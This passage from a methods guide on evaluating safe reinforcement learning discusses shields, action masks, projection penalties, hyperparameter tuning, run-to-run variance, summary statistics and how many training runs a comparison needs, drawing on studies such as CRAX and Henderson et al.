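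Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They illustrate it with a quadrotor in one fixed state. Without a safeguard, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe, after 50 updates. With projection, it stopped at an unsafe action whose projection was not the best safe action.

Their analysis covers only projection, but it suggests why random replacement might be affected less. Replacement also treats 0.5 and 0.9 alike, turning each into a random force between −1 and 0.4. But a random safe force usually earns less reward than a well-chosen one, so the estimated value drops at the edge of the safe range. A neural network tends to smooth this drop into a slope, which would lead the agent back to safe actions.

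A penalty equal to the squared size of the correction restores the missing slope for projection. The penalty is 0.01 for choosing 0.5 and 0.25 for choosing 0.9, so the agent learns to move back to 0.4, and from there it follows the ordinary reward to 0.2. Krasowski and colleagues used a constant penalty, which is the same at 0.5 and 0.9, but it still helped on their tasks. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties that grew with the correction often did better than constant ones.

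Recording the executed action harmed replacement for a different reason. PPO assumes that its current policy chose the recorded actions. A random replacement may be an action the policy would almost never choose, while a projected action is at least close to the original. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording executed actions only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's choices, such as SAC or TD3.

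Even "projection" can mean two methods. A researcher can treat it as part of the environment, as in the motor example, or build it into the policy and compute the gradient through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way, and that for some algorithms with randomised policies, such as A2C, every update is also the same. With deterministic policies, the two versions learn differently. In the paper's experiments, aliasing was more harmful when projection was part of the policy, but with a suitable remedy this version matched or beat the other in a range of environments. A paper that reports results for projection should state which version it used, what it recorded and whether there was a penalty.

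### The learning algorithm underneath

Most safety mechanisms sit on top of a general learning algorithm, which can matter more than the mechanism. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained Lagrangian methods based on PPO and on SAC for the same number of steps. On the task where a humanoid has to move under a low ceiling, the PPO version earned 2,719 and the SAC version 4,988, and both stayed within the cost limit. In the main results for that task, P3O, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID were much closer together, between about 2,300 and 3,700. A researcher who built a new safety mechanism on SAC and compared it with PPO-Lagrangian could easily credit the mechanism with SAC's advantage. (On another task, reaching a series of goals, the PPO version was ahead.)

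Two implementations of the same method can also learn at different speeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on a speed-limit task for a four-legged robot, once in CRAX and once with existing software for an older benchmark. Both ended with a reward near 3,000, but the CRAX version levelled off after about 1.0 million steps and the other after about 1.9 million. The physics engines, network sizes and treatment of extreme actions all differed. Comparing a new method with a curve copied from an older paper therefore risks showing a twofold difference in learning speed that the safety method didn't cause.

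Researchers can compare safety mechanisms fairly by running the same implementation of the same learner with each mechanism, and also with none. If a mechanism works only with one particular learner, running that learner without the mechanism provides a second baseline that shows how much the learner contributes.

### What each method knows in advance

A Lagrangian method needs only a cost signal and a limit. A restraining bolt also needs a rule and a way to detect the events in that rule. Varricchione and colleagues explain that the designer of a mask has to write the condition under which each action is safe. For a shield, a program derives these conditions from a rule about the whole system, but it needs a model of the environment.

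Varricchione and colleagues prove that a mask can restrict an agent exactly as a shield does if both have the same information. They left the water-tank task out of their published results because the masked and shielded agents would have learned the same policies. When a shield beats a mask in practice, a difference in information is the first explanation worth checking.

Equalising knowledge between shielded and unshielded agents is harder, but partly possible. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained agents on six grid tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Their shield uses a partial model that lists which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. They also used this model to build a state estimator, which tracks every state the world could currently be in. They gave the estimator's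 output to some unshielded agents and withheld it from some shielded ones.

The estimator helped on a task where the agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A shielded agent with the estimator learned quickly, while one without it needed about 2,000 episodes to learn what its observations meant. But unshielded agents made unsafe choices even with the estimator, and the shield sped up learning more than the estimator did. One reason is that shielded agents avoid crashing for long enough to find the reward. On the same task, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the goal after about 47 with it.

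The two kinds of agent were still not quite equal. The estimator uses the model only to interpret the past, while the shield also uses it to look ahead. A Lagrangian method has no obvious place for a model. In such cases the paper should state what information each method received and how much work was needed to supply it, because a reader without a model of the environment cannot use the shield.

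### Scoring every method on the same reward

Restraining bolts and penalties change the reward an agent receives, so that reward cannot be used to compare methods fairly. Suppose a bolt adds 20 to the return of every flight that stays out of the no-fly zone. A drone with this bolt avoids the zone by flying along the top row and gets a return of 32. A masked drone flies the same route and gets 12. A plot of these returns would put the bolt far ahead, even though the two drones behave identically. A penalty distorts the comparison in the other direction. With a penalty of 5 for entering the zone, a drone on the windy row gets about 13.4 per flight, although its return from deliveries alone is 14.1.

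Each method can train on whatever reward it needs, but the score should use only the task reward, here −1 per move and +20 on delivery. Krasowski and colleagues score this way, leaving the penalty out of the curves for agents trained with one. Violations then need a separate count, like the median of 164.5 that Varricchione and colleagues report for the robot with the bolt in Cocktail Party.

The task reward is sometimes a poor measure of what the designer wants. Boat Race, a test environment that Varricchione and colleagues took from an earlier collection, has a circular track of eight cells with a checkpoint on every second cell. The boat is supposed to complete clockwise laps. It loses 1 point per move and earns 3 whenever it reaches a checkpoint moving clockwise. A full lap takes eight moves and passes four checkpoints, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. But a boat that keeps backing off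 one checkpoint and returning to it also earns 3 points every second move, so it has the same total after eight moves.

The environment therefore has a separate performance score, the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise ones. The score is 8 for the lap and 0 for the boat that goes back and forth. Varricchione and colleagues trained a plain Q-learning agent and one with an action mask for ten runs of 200,000 steps each. The masked agent learned to complete laps and reached the maximum score of 100 per episode. The plain agent's median score was 0, although the two would have looked about equally good by reward alone.

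The mask's advantage here comes from prior knowledge. It allows the boat to move west, for example, only if the last checkpoint was the southern or the eastern one, so it already encodes the direction of the race. The plain agent had only a reward that did not distinguish racing from rocking back and forth. The experiment shows that a mask can make up for a flawed reward, but not that masked agents learn better from a good one. To test that, one could reward both agents for clockwise moves and compare them again.

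### Tuning can reverse a ranking

Learning algorithms have many settings, and researchers usually know the settings of their own method best. CRAX shows that trying to correct for this by using the same values for every method can itself determine which method wins.

In Point Push, a simple robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. FOCOPS had by far the highest reward of the safe methods in the main results at the easiest level. Tomilin and colleagues then varied one general setting at a time, with three runs per value. The clip limits how much one PPO update can change the probability of an action, and the entropy coefficient sets the agent's reward for keeping its choices random. The table gives the final rewards.

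| Settings | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (clip 0.3, entropy 0.005) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | not used |
| Entropy 0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Entropy 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

Lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 moved three methods from well below FOCOPS in reward to well above it. Their costs hardly changed, and PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit of 25, so the reversal does not come from accepting more risk. The clip has nothing to do with safety, and FOCOPS does not have one. The default values came from software for unconstrained walking robots, a different task from pushing a block around hazards.

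Using the same hyperparameter value for every method can favour some of them. All four methods use an entropy coefficient, for example, but raising it to 0.02 more than doubled the rewards of three and cut the fourth's by about 40 per cent. The choice of shared value can therefore decide which method wins. Three runs are few, but these gaps are far larger than the ones people usually argue about.

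The new order could also change, because FOCOPS has settings of its own. In a separate, longer experiment, lowering the setting that controls how far each update may move the policy raised FOCOPS's reward from 52.8 to 71.2. At that reward, FOCOPS would still be behind, but by much less.

Methods should therefore get equal tuning effort rather than identical settings. Each could have, say, 60 training runs for tuning whichever of its settings matter, then fresh runs with the chosen settings for the comparison. If tuning takes place on a real machine, violations during tuning count too. At 300 flights over the school per training run, the Lagrangian drone would make 6,000 in 20 tuning runs.

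### Equal steps, unequal time

Learning algorithms, like shields, differ in how much computation they need per step. In one CRAX task, PPO took 13 minutes to run 500 million steps and SAC took 41, partly because SAC reused each recorded step 16 times on average. If both had stopped after 13 minutes, SAC would have run about a third as many steps as PPO.

The time available for each decision also matters, because it limits how far ahead a shield can look. In the Snake experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, a shield that looked 17 steps ahead always finished within a second, while one that looked 20 steps ahead sometimes took about three seconds. A simulator can be paused until the slower shield finishes, but a moving robot may not be able to stop and wait. Shields should therefore be compared under the time limit they would face in use.

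### Testing with the shield on or off

As the Snake results showed, an agent trained behind a shield can do badly without it. Telling the agent which moves were bad didn't help much. Agents trained behind "informed" shields, which penalized each blocked action, won 776 and 741 of 1,000 games without protection, depending on how strict the shield was. The agent trained behind an ordinary shield won 698, and the agent that had always played unprotected won 870.

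Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. The agent receives it for a move that might lead to a collision some steps later, which makes the actual danger harder to learn.

Carr and colleagues got a very different result. Their agents trained for 5,000 episodes. Some had a shield throughout, some never had one, and others lost it after the first 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or gradually. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

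| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |

In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell from 1 to 0. When the shield is active nine times out of ten, one forbidden action in ten gets through, so the agent experiences the consequences while most of its behaviour is still safe. By the time the shield is gone, the agent has learned to act without it. The Snake agents, by contrast, trained entirely with the shield on, and it was removed only for testing, when their policies could no longer change.

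The two studies also used different learners and tasks, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Carr's tasks were hard for an unprotected agent, which on one task learned to hide in a corner for a reward of −100 when 991 was possible. An agent that is never protected is therefore a weak baseline. Carr's own study gives better evidence for gradual removal, because changing only how protection was removed cut violations after learning from 502 to 5. But gradual removal still caused 27 violations during learning, which rules it out for a machine that must not fail even once.

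A test should match how people will use the agent. If the shield will stay on, every agent should have it in the test, including any that trained without one. When the Snake agents all had the shield in the test, they played almost equally well, so shielded training had prevented many collisions during training without producing a better final player. In the car-following experiment by Brorholt and colleagues, however, training with the shield made a large difference.

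## Why do runs of the same method differ, and what does averaging do about it?

Two runs of the same method can end with very different policies even when only the random seed differs. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves were far apart. A t-test, which checks whether chance could plausibly explain a difference between averages, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Someone who saw the plot without labels would have thought it showed one algorithm clearly outperforming another.

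Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and one of those splits puts the five best runs together. The researchers do not explain in the main text how they chose their split, so the experiment shows that an average of five runs can be misleading, but not how often this happens.

Differences between runs still complicate recent comparisons. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars using PPO-Lagrangian plus a bonus from an image model that rates how safe each scene looks. In the densest traffic, the bonus cut the share of catastrophic episodes (those whose cost exceeded four times the limit) from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent, a drop of 12.2 percentage points. They also trained a second set of runs with the same configuration, and the two sets differed by 8.2 points. They concluded that the improvement was probably real but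 its size was uncertain.

### Where the differences come from

A run's seed determines the exploratory actions and the gusts of wind, as well as the initial weights of the neural network and, in many algorithms, the random batches of recorded experience the agent learns from. Small differences between runs can grow, because an agent's actions determine what data it learns from next.

Two training runs with the same seed can still differ, even though the seed fixes the random numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, in standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. Training can then amplify a difference in the last decimal place until the runs produce different policies.

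Whether repeating a seed reproduces the same result depends on the setup. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small networks on a laptop processor and repeated six runs with their original seeds. All six ended with exactly the same weights. Tetteh and Fleming's two sets of runs in dense traffic shared four seeds, yet the sets differed by 11.5 points on those seeds. Hardware may not be the only reason, since their driving simulator can also redraw the traffic regardless of the seed.

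Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, separated the sources of variation more systematically. They retrained a large AI agent that operates websites so that it would stop making specific mistakes. On the hardest of three tasks, the choice of training data explained 48 per cent of the variance in the results. The seed explained at most 10 per cent on any task. Most of the rest came from differences between runs with the same data and the same seed. Counting complete runs is therefore safer than counting seeds, and publishing the seeds doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the runs.

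Initial weights explained little of the difference between runs in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021). The paper compared pairs of runs on five simulated control tasks. The two runs in each pair shared their initial weights and first experience, but all other randomness differed, and their scores were almost uncorrelated.

### How a run learns to stand still

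Early accidents do the most damage when they send a run towards a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Suppose a robot needs four steps to cross a road, and the green light lasts just long enough for it to take them. At each of four moments, the robot steps forward with probability *p* and otherwise waits. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 20 for reaching the other side. If the light changes first, it goes back to the kerb. Its average return is 20*p*⁴ − 4*p*, which is 16 if it always steps and 0 if it never does.

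1. The robot starts with *p* = 0.5, so one attempt in 16 succeeds. At this point, raising *p* a little would raise the average return, so a perfectly informed learner would go on to cross every time.
2. In 52 per cent of runs, the first ten attempts all fail. The robot has then learned only that steps cost points, so it steps less often.
3. Once *p* falls below about 0.37, stepping a little more often really does lower the average return. Even an accurate estimate of the slope now pushes *p* towards zero.
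4. At *p* = 0.1, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The robot almost never sees the 20 points that could change its behaviour, and it ends up standing on the kerb.

Even with the same algorithm and task, a run that succeeds early can end with a return of 16, while one that doesn't can end with 0. The number of these unlucky runs that get stuck depends on how strongly the robot reacts to its first failures.

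*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a grid world where an agent has to cross an island without entering the water. Deep Q-network agents that received penalties for early failures came to rate every cell as risky, and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended. When given each cell's distance from the water, the agents explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

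A safety method can also cause the problem by being too cautious. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent can take a short path that occasionally has a very high cost or a long path with a fixed, acceptable cost. A risk-averse agent took neither, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long path and didn't try that path enough to correct its estimate.

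A run can get stuck even without an accident. In one *NFQ2.0* (2025) experiment, an agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart, and it incurred lower costs only near the goal position. One run in five never reached that position in 300 episodes, so it learned nothing useful. In the other runs, costs dropped quickly once the agent had reached it.

Runs can also fail for reasons other than poor exploration. Bjorck and colleagues trained 40 runs per task and found that several runs on a walking task never recovered from a bad start. In the failed runs they examined, the network's outputs were so large that every action stayed near its maximum or minimum. At those extremes, a small change to the weights hardly changes the action, so the agent gets almost no signal to improve. Changes to the network and the learning rule cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by more than a factor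 of three and raised the average reward. A large spread between runs can therefore come from a defect in the method that its designers may be able to fix.

### Three kinds of noise

Scores vary for three reasons, and each has its own remedy.

| Scores differ between | Because | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes of one policy | Starting states and events vary | More test episodes |
| Checkpoints of one run | The policy keeps changing | Averaging over checkpoints (smoothing) |
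| Runs | Each run learned something different | More runs |

Suppose a researcher averages the scores of *n* runs, with *k* checkpoints per run and *m* test episodes per checkpoint. If the three kinds of error are independent, the variance of the average is

σ²(runs)/*n* + σ²(checkpoints)/(*nk*) + σ²(episodes)/(*nkm*).

More test episodes shrink only the last term, and more checkpoints shrink the last two. Only more runs shrink the first term, so if *n* = 1, it stays at full size however thoroughly the researcher tests that run.

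In Reveron-Fonseca's study, agents searched small grid maps for a red ball, and each run's score was its success rate on 64 test maps. From the published variances for the agent without memory, we can compare two ways of using 640 test episodes. If they all go to one run, the standard deviation of the result is about 6.1 percentage points, and even unlimited testing would only reduce it to 5.9. If they are spread over ten runs, it is about 2.4. Ten runs need ten times as much training as one, but extra testing can replace only a few of them. For comparing agents with and without memory, tripling the tests would cut the number of runs needed to detect a five-point gap only from 43 to 36.

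Training runs of the same method can differ far more than repeated tests of one model. *Projected Distillation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics three times with the same method, and the three models scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on the same test. The differences between runs were roughly fifty times as large as the differences between repeated tests of one model. A narrow error bar around 0.749 would have been correct for that model but would not have shown that another run could score 0.311. *What Broke & Why* therefore accepts only the spread between independent runs as a basis for deciding how many runs a claim needs.

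Test noise affects some scores more than others. Reveron-Fonseca also classified each run by whether the agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that it passed a threshold in two tests in a row. Repeating the tests on the saved checkpoints changed the classification for 8 of the 30 runs with memory, and test noise accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in the classifications. Anyone who reports steps to threshold should therefore use many test episodes as well as many runs.

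Smoothing reduces the noise between checkpoints. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained each of five methods 50 times on each of two tasks. They tested the current policy every 1,000 steps and scored each run by the final value of a moving average of the test results, which gave most weight to roughly the last 10,000 steps.

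Smoothing made little difference to the researchers' own method, which works out the hidden cause of a change in the environment, because the last 20 test results in a typical run had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points. For the two deep Q-networks, it was between 5.1 and 21.0 points, depending on the version and the task. If errors at successive checkpoints are independent, averaging 20 results reduces the standard deviation to about 22 per cent of its original size, so 21 points become about 4.7. When the researchers scored runs by the last checkpoint alone, scores varied more between the deep Q-network runs, but the new method still beat the better of the two networks on both tasks.

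Smoothing also changes what is scored, because a smoothed score describes the last several policies together, while people usually deploy only one. In one of the tasks, 39 of the 50 runs of the better deep Q-network fell at least once during the last 20 checkpoints from completing a required sequence in at least 90 per cent of test episodes to completing it in at most 20 per cent. Someone who deployed the final policy might therefore have got one that performed badly. If people will use the method that way, the report should include these swings.

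### Does averaging guard against local optima?

Averaging keeps one lucky or unlucky run from standing for the whole method, though it doesn't get any run out of a local optimum. Suppose eight of ten runs end with a return of 1.0 and two with 0. A researcher who had trained only one robot would have reported either a perfect method or a useless one. The average of the ten runs, 0.8, is a much better estimate of the method's average return over many runs.

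But no run earned 0.8, and a reader could mistake eight perfect robots and two failures for ten fairly good ones. With costs, this mistake can be dangerous. If eight runs have a cost of 5 per episode and two have a cost of 80, the average is 20, which is below a limit of 25. The method appears safe, yet one policy in five exceeds the limit more than threefold, and anyone who uses one of those policies gets its cost of 80 rather than the average.

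Corazza and colleagues found a real case in which individual runs differed widely from their average. In one of their tasks, an agent treats a simulated patient whose symptoms keep getting worse until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order. One baseline, ordinary Q-learning, does not remember the visits. Averaged over all 50 runs, it completed the sequence in 42 per cent of test episodes, but 16 runs completed it in at most 15 per cent of episodes and 25 completed it in more than half.

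Sahu and Pandey's agents for operating websites varied even more. Five runs that were supposed to teach the agent to click on a particular filter had success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. The mean is 0.53, and no run came within 0.2 of it. In another experiment with ten runs, the results seemed to form two clusters, and Sahu and Pandey estimated that a single run had about a 30 per cent chance of landing in the bad one. (The evidence for two clusters was suggestive rather than conclusive, with p = 0.07.)

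Average learning curves can mislead in the same way. If five agents each jump from 0 to 1 at different times, their average rises in five small steps and looks like gradual learning, even though no agent learned gradually.

If every run ends in the same local optimum, averaging will not reveal this. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. A hundred runs that all learned to flail would produce a smooth, rising curve with a very narrow error band. The researchers recommend showing recordings of the learned behaviour as well as returns. Comparing the returns with those of a known good solution would also reveal the problem, since TRPO averaged 214 on this task.

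### Which summary shows the bad runs?

The table summarizes the ten invented runs in five common ways. A return of 0 counts as a failure, and a cost above 25 counts as unsafe.

| Summary | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 20 |
| Median | 1.0 | 5 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.0 | 5 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 0 | 80 |
| Share of failed or unsafe runs | 20% | 20% |

The **mean** is right for someone who will train many agents and cares about their total reward or total harm. Every run affects it, but a few disastrous runs can produce the same mean as a slight weakness in all runs.

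The **median** describes a typical run. It does not reflect how bad the worst runs are, and it can change abruptly. If the share of failures rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the median return would fall from 1.0 to 0.

The **interquartile mean** leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommended it because it needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision, and many papers have since adopted it. It works well when extreme results are a nuisance, but in safe learning they are often the results people most need to know about. On a single task, the interquartile mean can exclude them completely if they make up less than a quarter of the runs.

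The **mean of the worst runs**, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), measures only a method's worst results. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used it for agents that learn only from a fixed dataset. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with a new dataset, and reported both the overall mean and the mean of the worst ten runs. In a maze based on Pac-Man, the mean of the worst ten runs with a shield was better than the overall mean without one, for every dataset size. Across their four tasks, the shield generally helped the worst runs more than the average run, so the overall mean alone would have understated its benefit.

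Few researchers can run a deep-learning method 1,000 times. With ten runs, the worst fifth is two runs, so its mean is very imprecise. If a method fails one time in five, ten runs have an 11 per cent chance of including no failures.

The **share of failed or unsafe runs** is the easiest measure to understand, but it depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. A performance profile avoids this choice because, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) explains, it plots the share of results above every possible score. For the ten invented runs, the profile would be flat at 80 per cent for all returns between 0 and 1, which shows that there are two groups.

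A paper about safety should report the mean, the share of unsafe runs and the worst run. With only ten or twenty runs, it can plot every run. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to this. It tests ten runs per method on 1,000 episodes each and reports the interquartile mean, the mean, the largest violation in any episode and the safety rate of the least safe run.

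These summaries are of little use if the researcher has left out the bad runs. Henderson and colleagues noted that it was not uncommon for researchers to select the top few of their runs. If run scores follow a normal distribution, the best five of ten average about 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean, which is often more than the improvement a paper claims. In the invented example, the best five would have a return of 1.0 and a cost of 5, and both failures would be left out. Keeping the best of ten trained policies is fine if the researcher tests it on new episodes, as with the best checkpoint, but the researcher should also count the training and accidents of all ten runs.

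### What the shaded band means

The shaded band around the average in most plots of learning curves can show any of three things, depending on the paper. Here are all three for the invented returns, with ten runs and with a hundred runs in the same proportions.

| Band | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± standard deviation | 0.8 ± 0.42 | 0.8 ± 0.40 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
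| Minimum to maximum | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The standard deviation describes how much runs differ. Adding runs makes the estimate of it more reliable but doesn't make it smaller. The confidence interval describes how precisely the experiment estimates the mean, and it shrinks as runs are added. A narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that the runs are alike. In the table, the interval for a hundred runs excludes both 0 and 1, although every run scored either 0 or 1.

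The minimum-to-maximum band shows the worst run, which is useful for safety. But it tends to widen as runs are added, so a method with twenty runs will usually look less stable than an equally good one with five.

The confidence intervals in the table come from the bootstrap. A program draws ten runs at random from the ten available, allowing repeats, and takes their average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages. This works poorly with very few runs. If a method fails one time in five, there is a 51 per cent chance that three runs will all succeed, and the bootstrap interval then has no width. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow, and Tomilin and colleagues warn that a small number of runs can understate the variance.

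The program also has to draw whole runs rather than individual test episodes. Tetteh and Fleming did this, although they had 500 test episodes per method in dense traffic, and their interval for the 12.2-point improvement is 3.2 to 21.8 points. Sahu and Pandey pooled all 105 test cases from their five filter-clicking runs and obtained an interval of 0.44 to 0.63, which is reasonable for those five trained agents. If we treat the five runs as the observations, a standard t-interval is about 0.05 to 1.0, so the experiment provides very little information about how well a sixth run would do.

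## How many runs are needed?

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Sahu and Pandey's five filter-clicking runs were compatible with an average success rate anywhere from about 5 to 100 per cent. Five runs can still be enough to show that a method that nearly always succeeds beats one that nearly always fails, but it takes about 200 runs of each method to reliably distinguish a 10 per cent failure rate from a 20 per cent one.

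### A difference in averages

Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between runs of one method, Δ the true difference between two methods' averages, and *n* the number of runs per method. An average of *n* runs has variance σ²/*n*. If σ is the same for both methods, the difference between their averages has variance 2σ²/*n* and standard error σ√(2/*n*).

A test at the 5 per cent level declares a difference when the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap that large in 5 per cent of experiments with equally good methods. For 80 per cent power, four experiments in five must land beyond the threshold when the methods really differ, so the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

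Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*).

Solving for *n* gives the general formula

*n* = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ²/Δ²,

where α is the chance of a false alarm, β is the chance of missing a true difference, and z with a subscript *q* is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *q*. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, *n* is about 15.7 × σ²/Δ². If the difference equals the spread between runs, each method needs about 16 runs. If it is half the spread, each needs about 63, and if it is a quarter, about 252. For success rates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 points takes 16, 44 and 99 runs per method.

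The formula gives slightly too few runs because it treats σ as known. An exact calculation gives 17 runs instead of 16, and 64 instead of 63. The error matters more when the difference is very large. When Δ is twice σ, the formula gives 4 runs, but 6 are needed.

With too few runs, the differences that reach significance also tend to be exaggerated. If the true difference equals the spread and each method has five runs, the power is only about 29 per cent. The observed difference must be about 1.5 times the measured spread to be significant, so significant results will usually overstate the true difference by half or more.

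Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, applied this reasoning to two versions of the DDPG learning algorithm on HalfCheetah. One explored by perturbing its actions and the other by perturbing its network's weights. After five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The paper estimates the chance of missing a true difference of that size at 51 per cent with five runs and 19 per cent with ten. These figures match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, chosen in advance. A two-sided test would miss the difference nearly two thirds of the time with five runs and about 30 per cent of the time with ten. The formula above gives 12 runs.

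The number of runs needed can depend as much on the choice of score as on the choice of methods. For Reveron-Fonseca's agents with and without memory, detecting a gap in final success rate takes 3 runs of each if the gap is 20 points, 11 if it is 10 points and 43 if it is 5. Detecting a 10-point gap in the share of runs that "acquired" the task takes 93, because that yes-or-no measure is so noisy. Broader claims also need more runs. Estimating the gap in success to within 5 points takes 21 runs if the claim covers only the fixed set of test maps, but 178 if it covers new maps of the same kind. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from having only 64 maps, so adding maps would help more than adding runs. Reveron-Fonseca concludes that advice such as "use ten seeds" cannot be right in general.

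### Testing the difference

Here are invented returns from five runs of two methods.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Method B | 10 | 13 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 11 |

**Welch's test** divides the difference between the averages by its estimated standard error:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two samples. Unlike the ordinary t-test, it does not assume that both methods vary equally, which matters when one of them is a stable method and the other sometimes collapses. In the example, both variances are 2.5, so t = 2/√(0.5 + 0.5) = 2. With so few runs the threshold is 2.31 rather than 1.96, because the standard deviations are themselves rough estimates. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 4.3, so the experiment does not establish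 that A is better.

The **bootstrap** resamples each method's runs, as described earlier, and takes the difference between the averages each time. For the same ten numbers, it gives an interval of about 0.2 to 3.8, which excludes zero. This is not stronger evidence of a difference, because five runs per method contain too little of the variation that further runs would show, and the bootstrap does not correct for this.

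Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find a difference between algorithms where none exists. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm and tested the groups against each other, so any significant difference was a false alarm. With few runs per group, the false-alarm rate was about 10 per cent for the bootstrap, instead of the intended 5, and only slightly above 5 for Welch's test. In another of their examples, two sets of five runs of the same program differed with p = 0.031.

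Some researchers advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) uses the bootstrap by default and switches to a t-interval below about 8 runs. Between 8 and 20 runs, a cautious researcher can calculate both intervals and report the wider one.

Krishnamachari also recommends rank tests as the default for computing experiments. The Mann–Whitney test, for instance, checks whether a run of one method tends to score higher than a run of the other. This suits data with a few extreme values, but it doesn't test which method has the higher average. In the first section, a drone trained by method A beat one trained by method B 80 per cent of the time, yet A's average return was 1.3 and B's was 12. With enough runs, a rank test would correctly show that A tends to score higher, and Welch's test would correctly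 show that B has the higher average.

### Pairing runs by seed

If both methods were run on the same five seeds, the results in the table can be compared in pairs. The differences within pairs are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 0, which average 2 with a standard error of 0.71. This gives t = 2.83, just above the significance threshold of 2.78 for five pairs, whereas the unpaired comparison was inconclusive.

Pairing works because the two columns rise and fall together. If both methods have the same spread σ and their scores under a shared seed have correlation ρ, each difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). In the table ρ is 0.5, which halves the variance and roughly halves the number of runs needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives this condition for simulated economies, where a seed fixes the random numbers of a whole training run. If ρ is zero, pairing doesn't reduce the variance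 and slightly raises the threshold for significance.

In deep reinforcement learning, the correlation ρ between paired runs may well be close to zero. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation even between runs of the same method that started from the same weights. Reveron-Fonseca used the same 30 seeds for two agents, whose scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the paired runs were unrelated, the differences between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 12.0 points, and the value calculated from the published interval is about 12.2. Pairing therefore did not reduce the number of runs needed, even though repeating a seed on that computer reproduced the weights exactly.

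Pairing is more promising when the seed determines something that affects both methods alike, such as the layout of the hazards. Giving both methods the same layouts takes no extra work, but researchers must decide to use a paired test before they see the results. Otherwise, they could run both tests on the table above and report only the one that found a significant difference.

### Many comparisons at once

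CRAX compares seven safe methods, which gives 21 pairs on every task. If all seven were equally good and the 21 tests were independent, testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would give a 66 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

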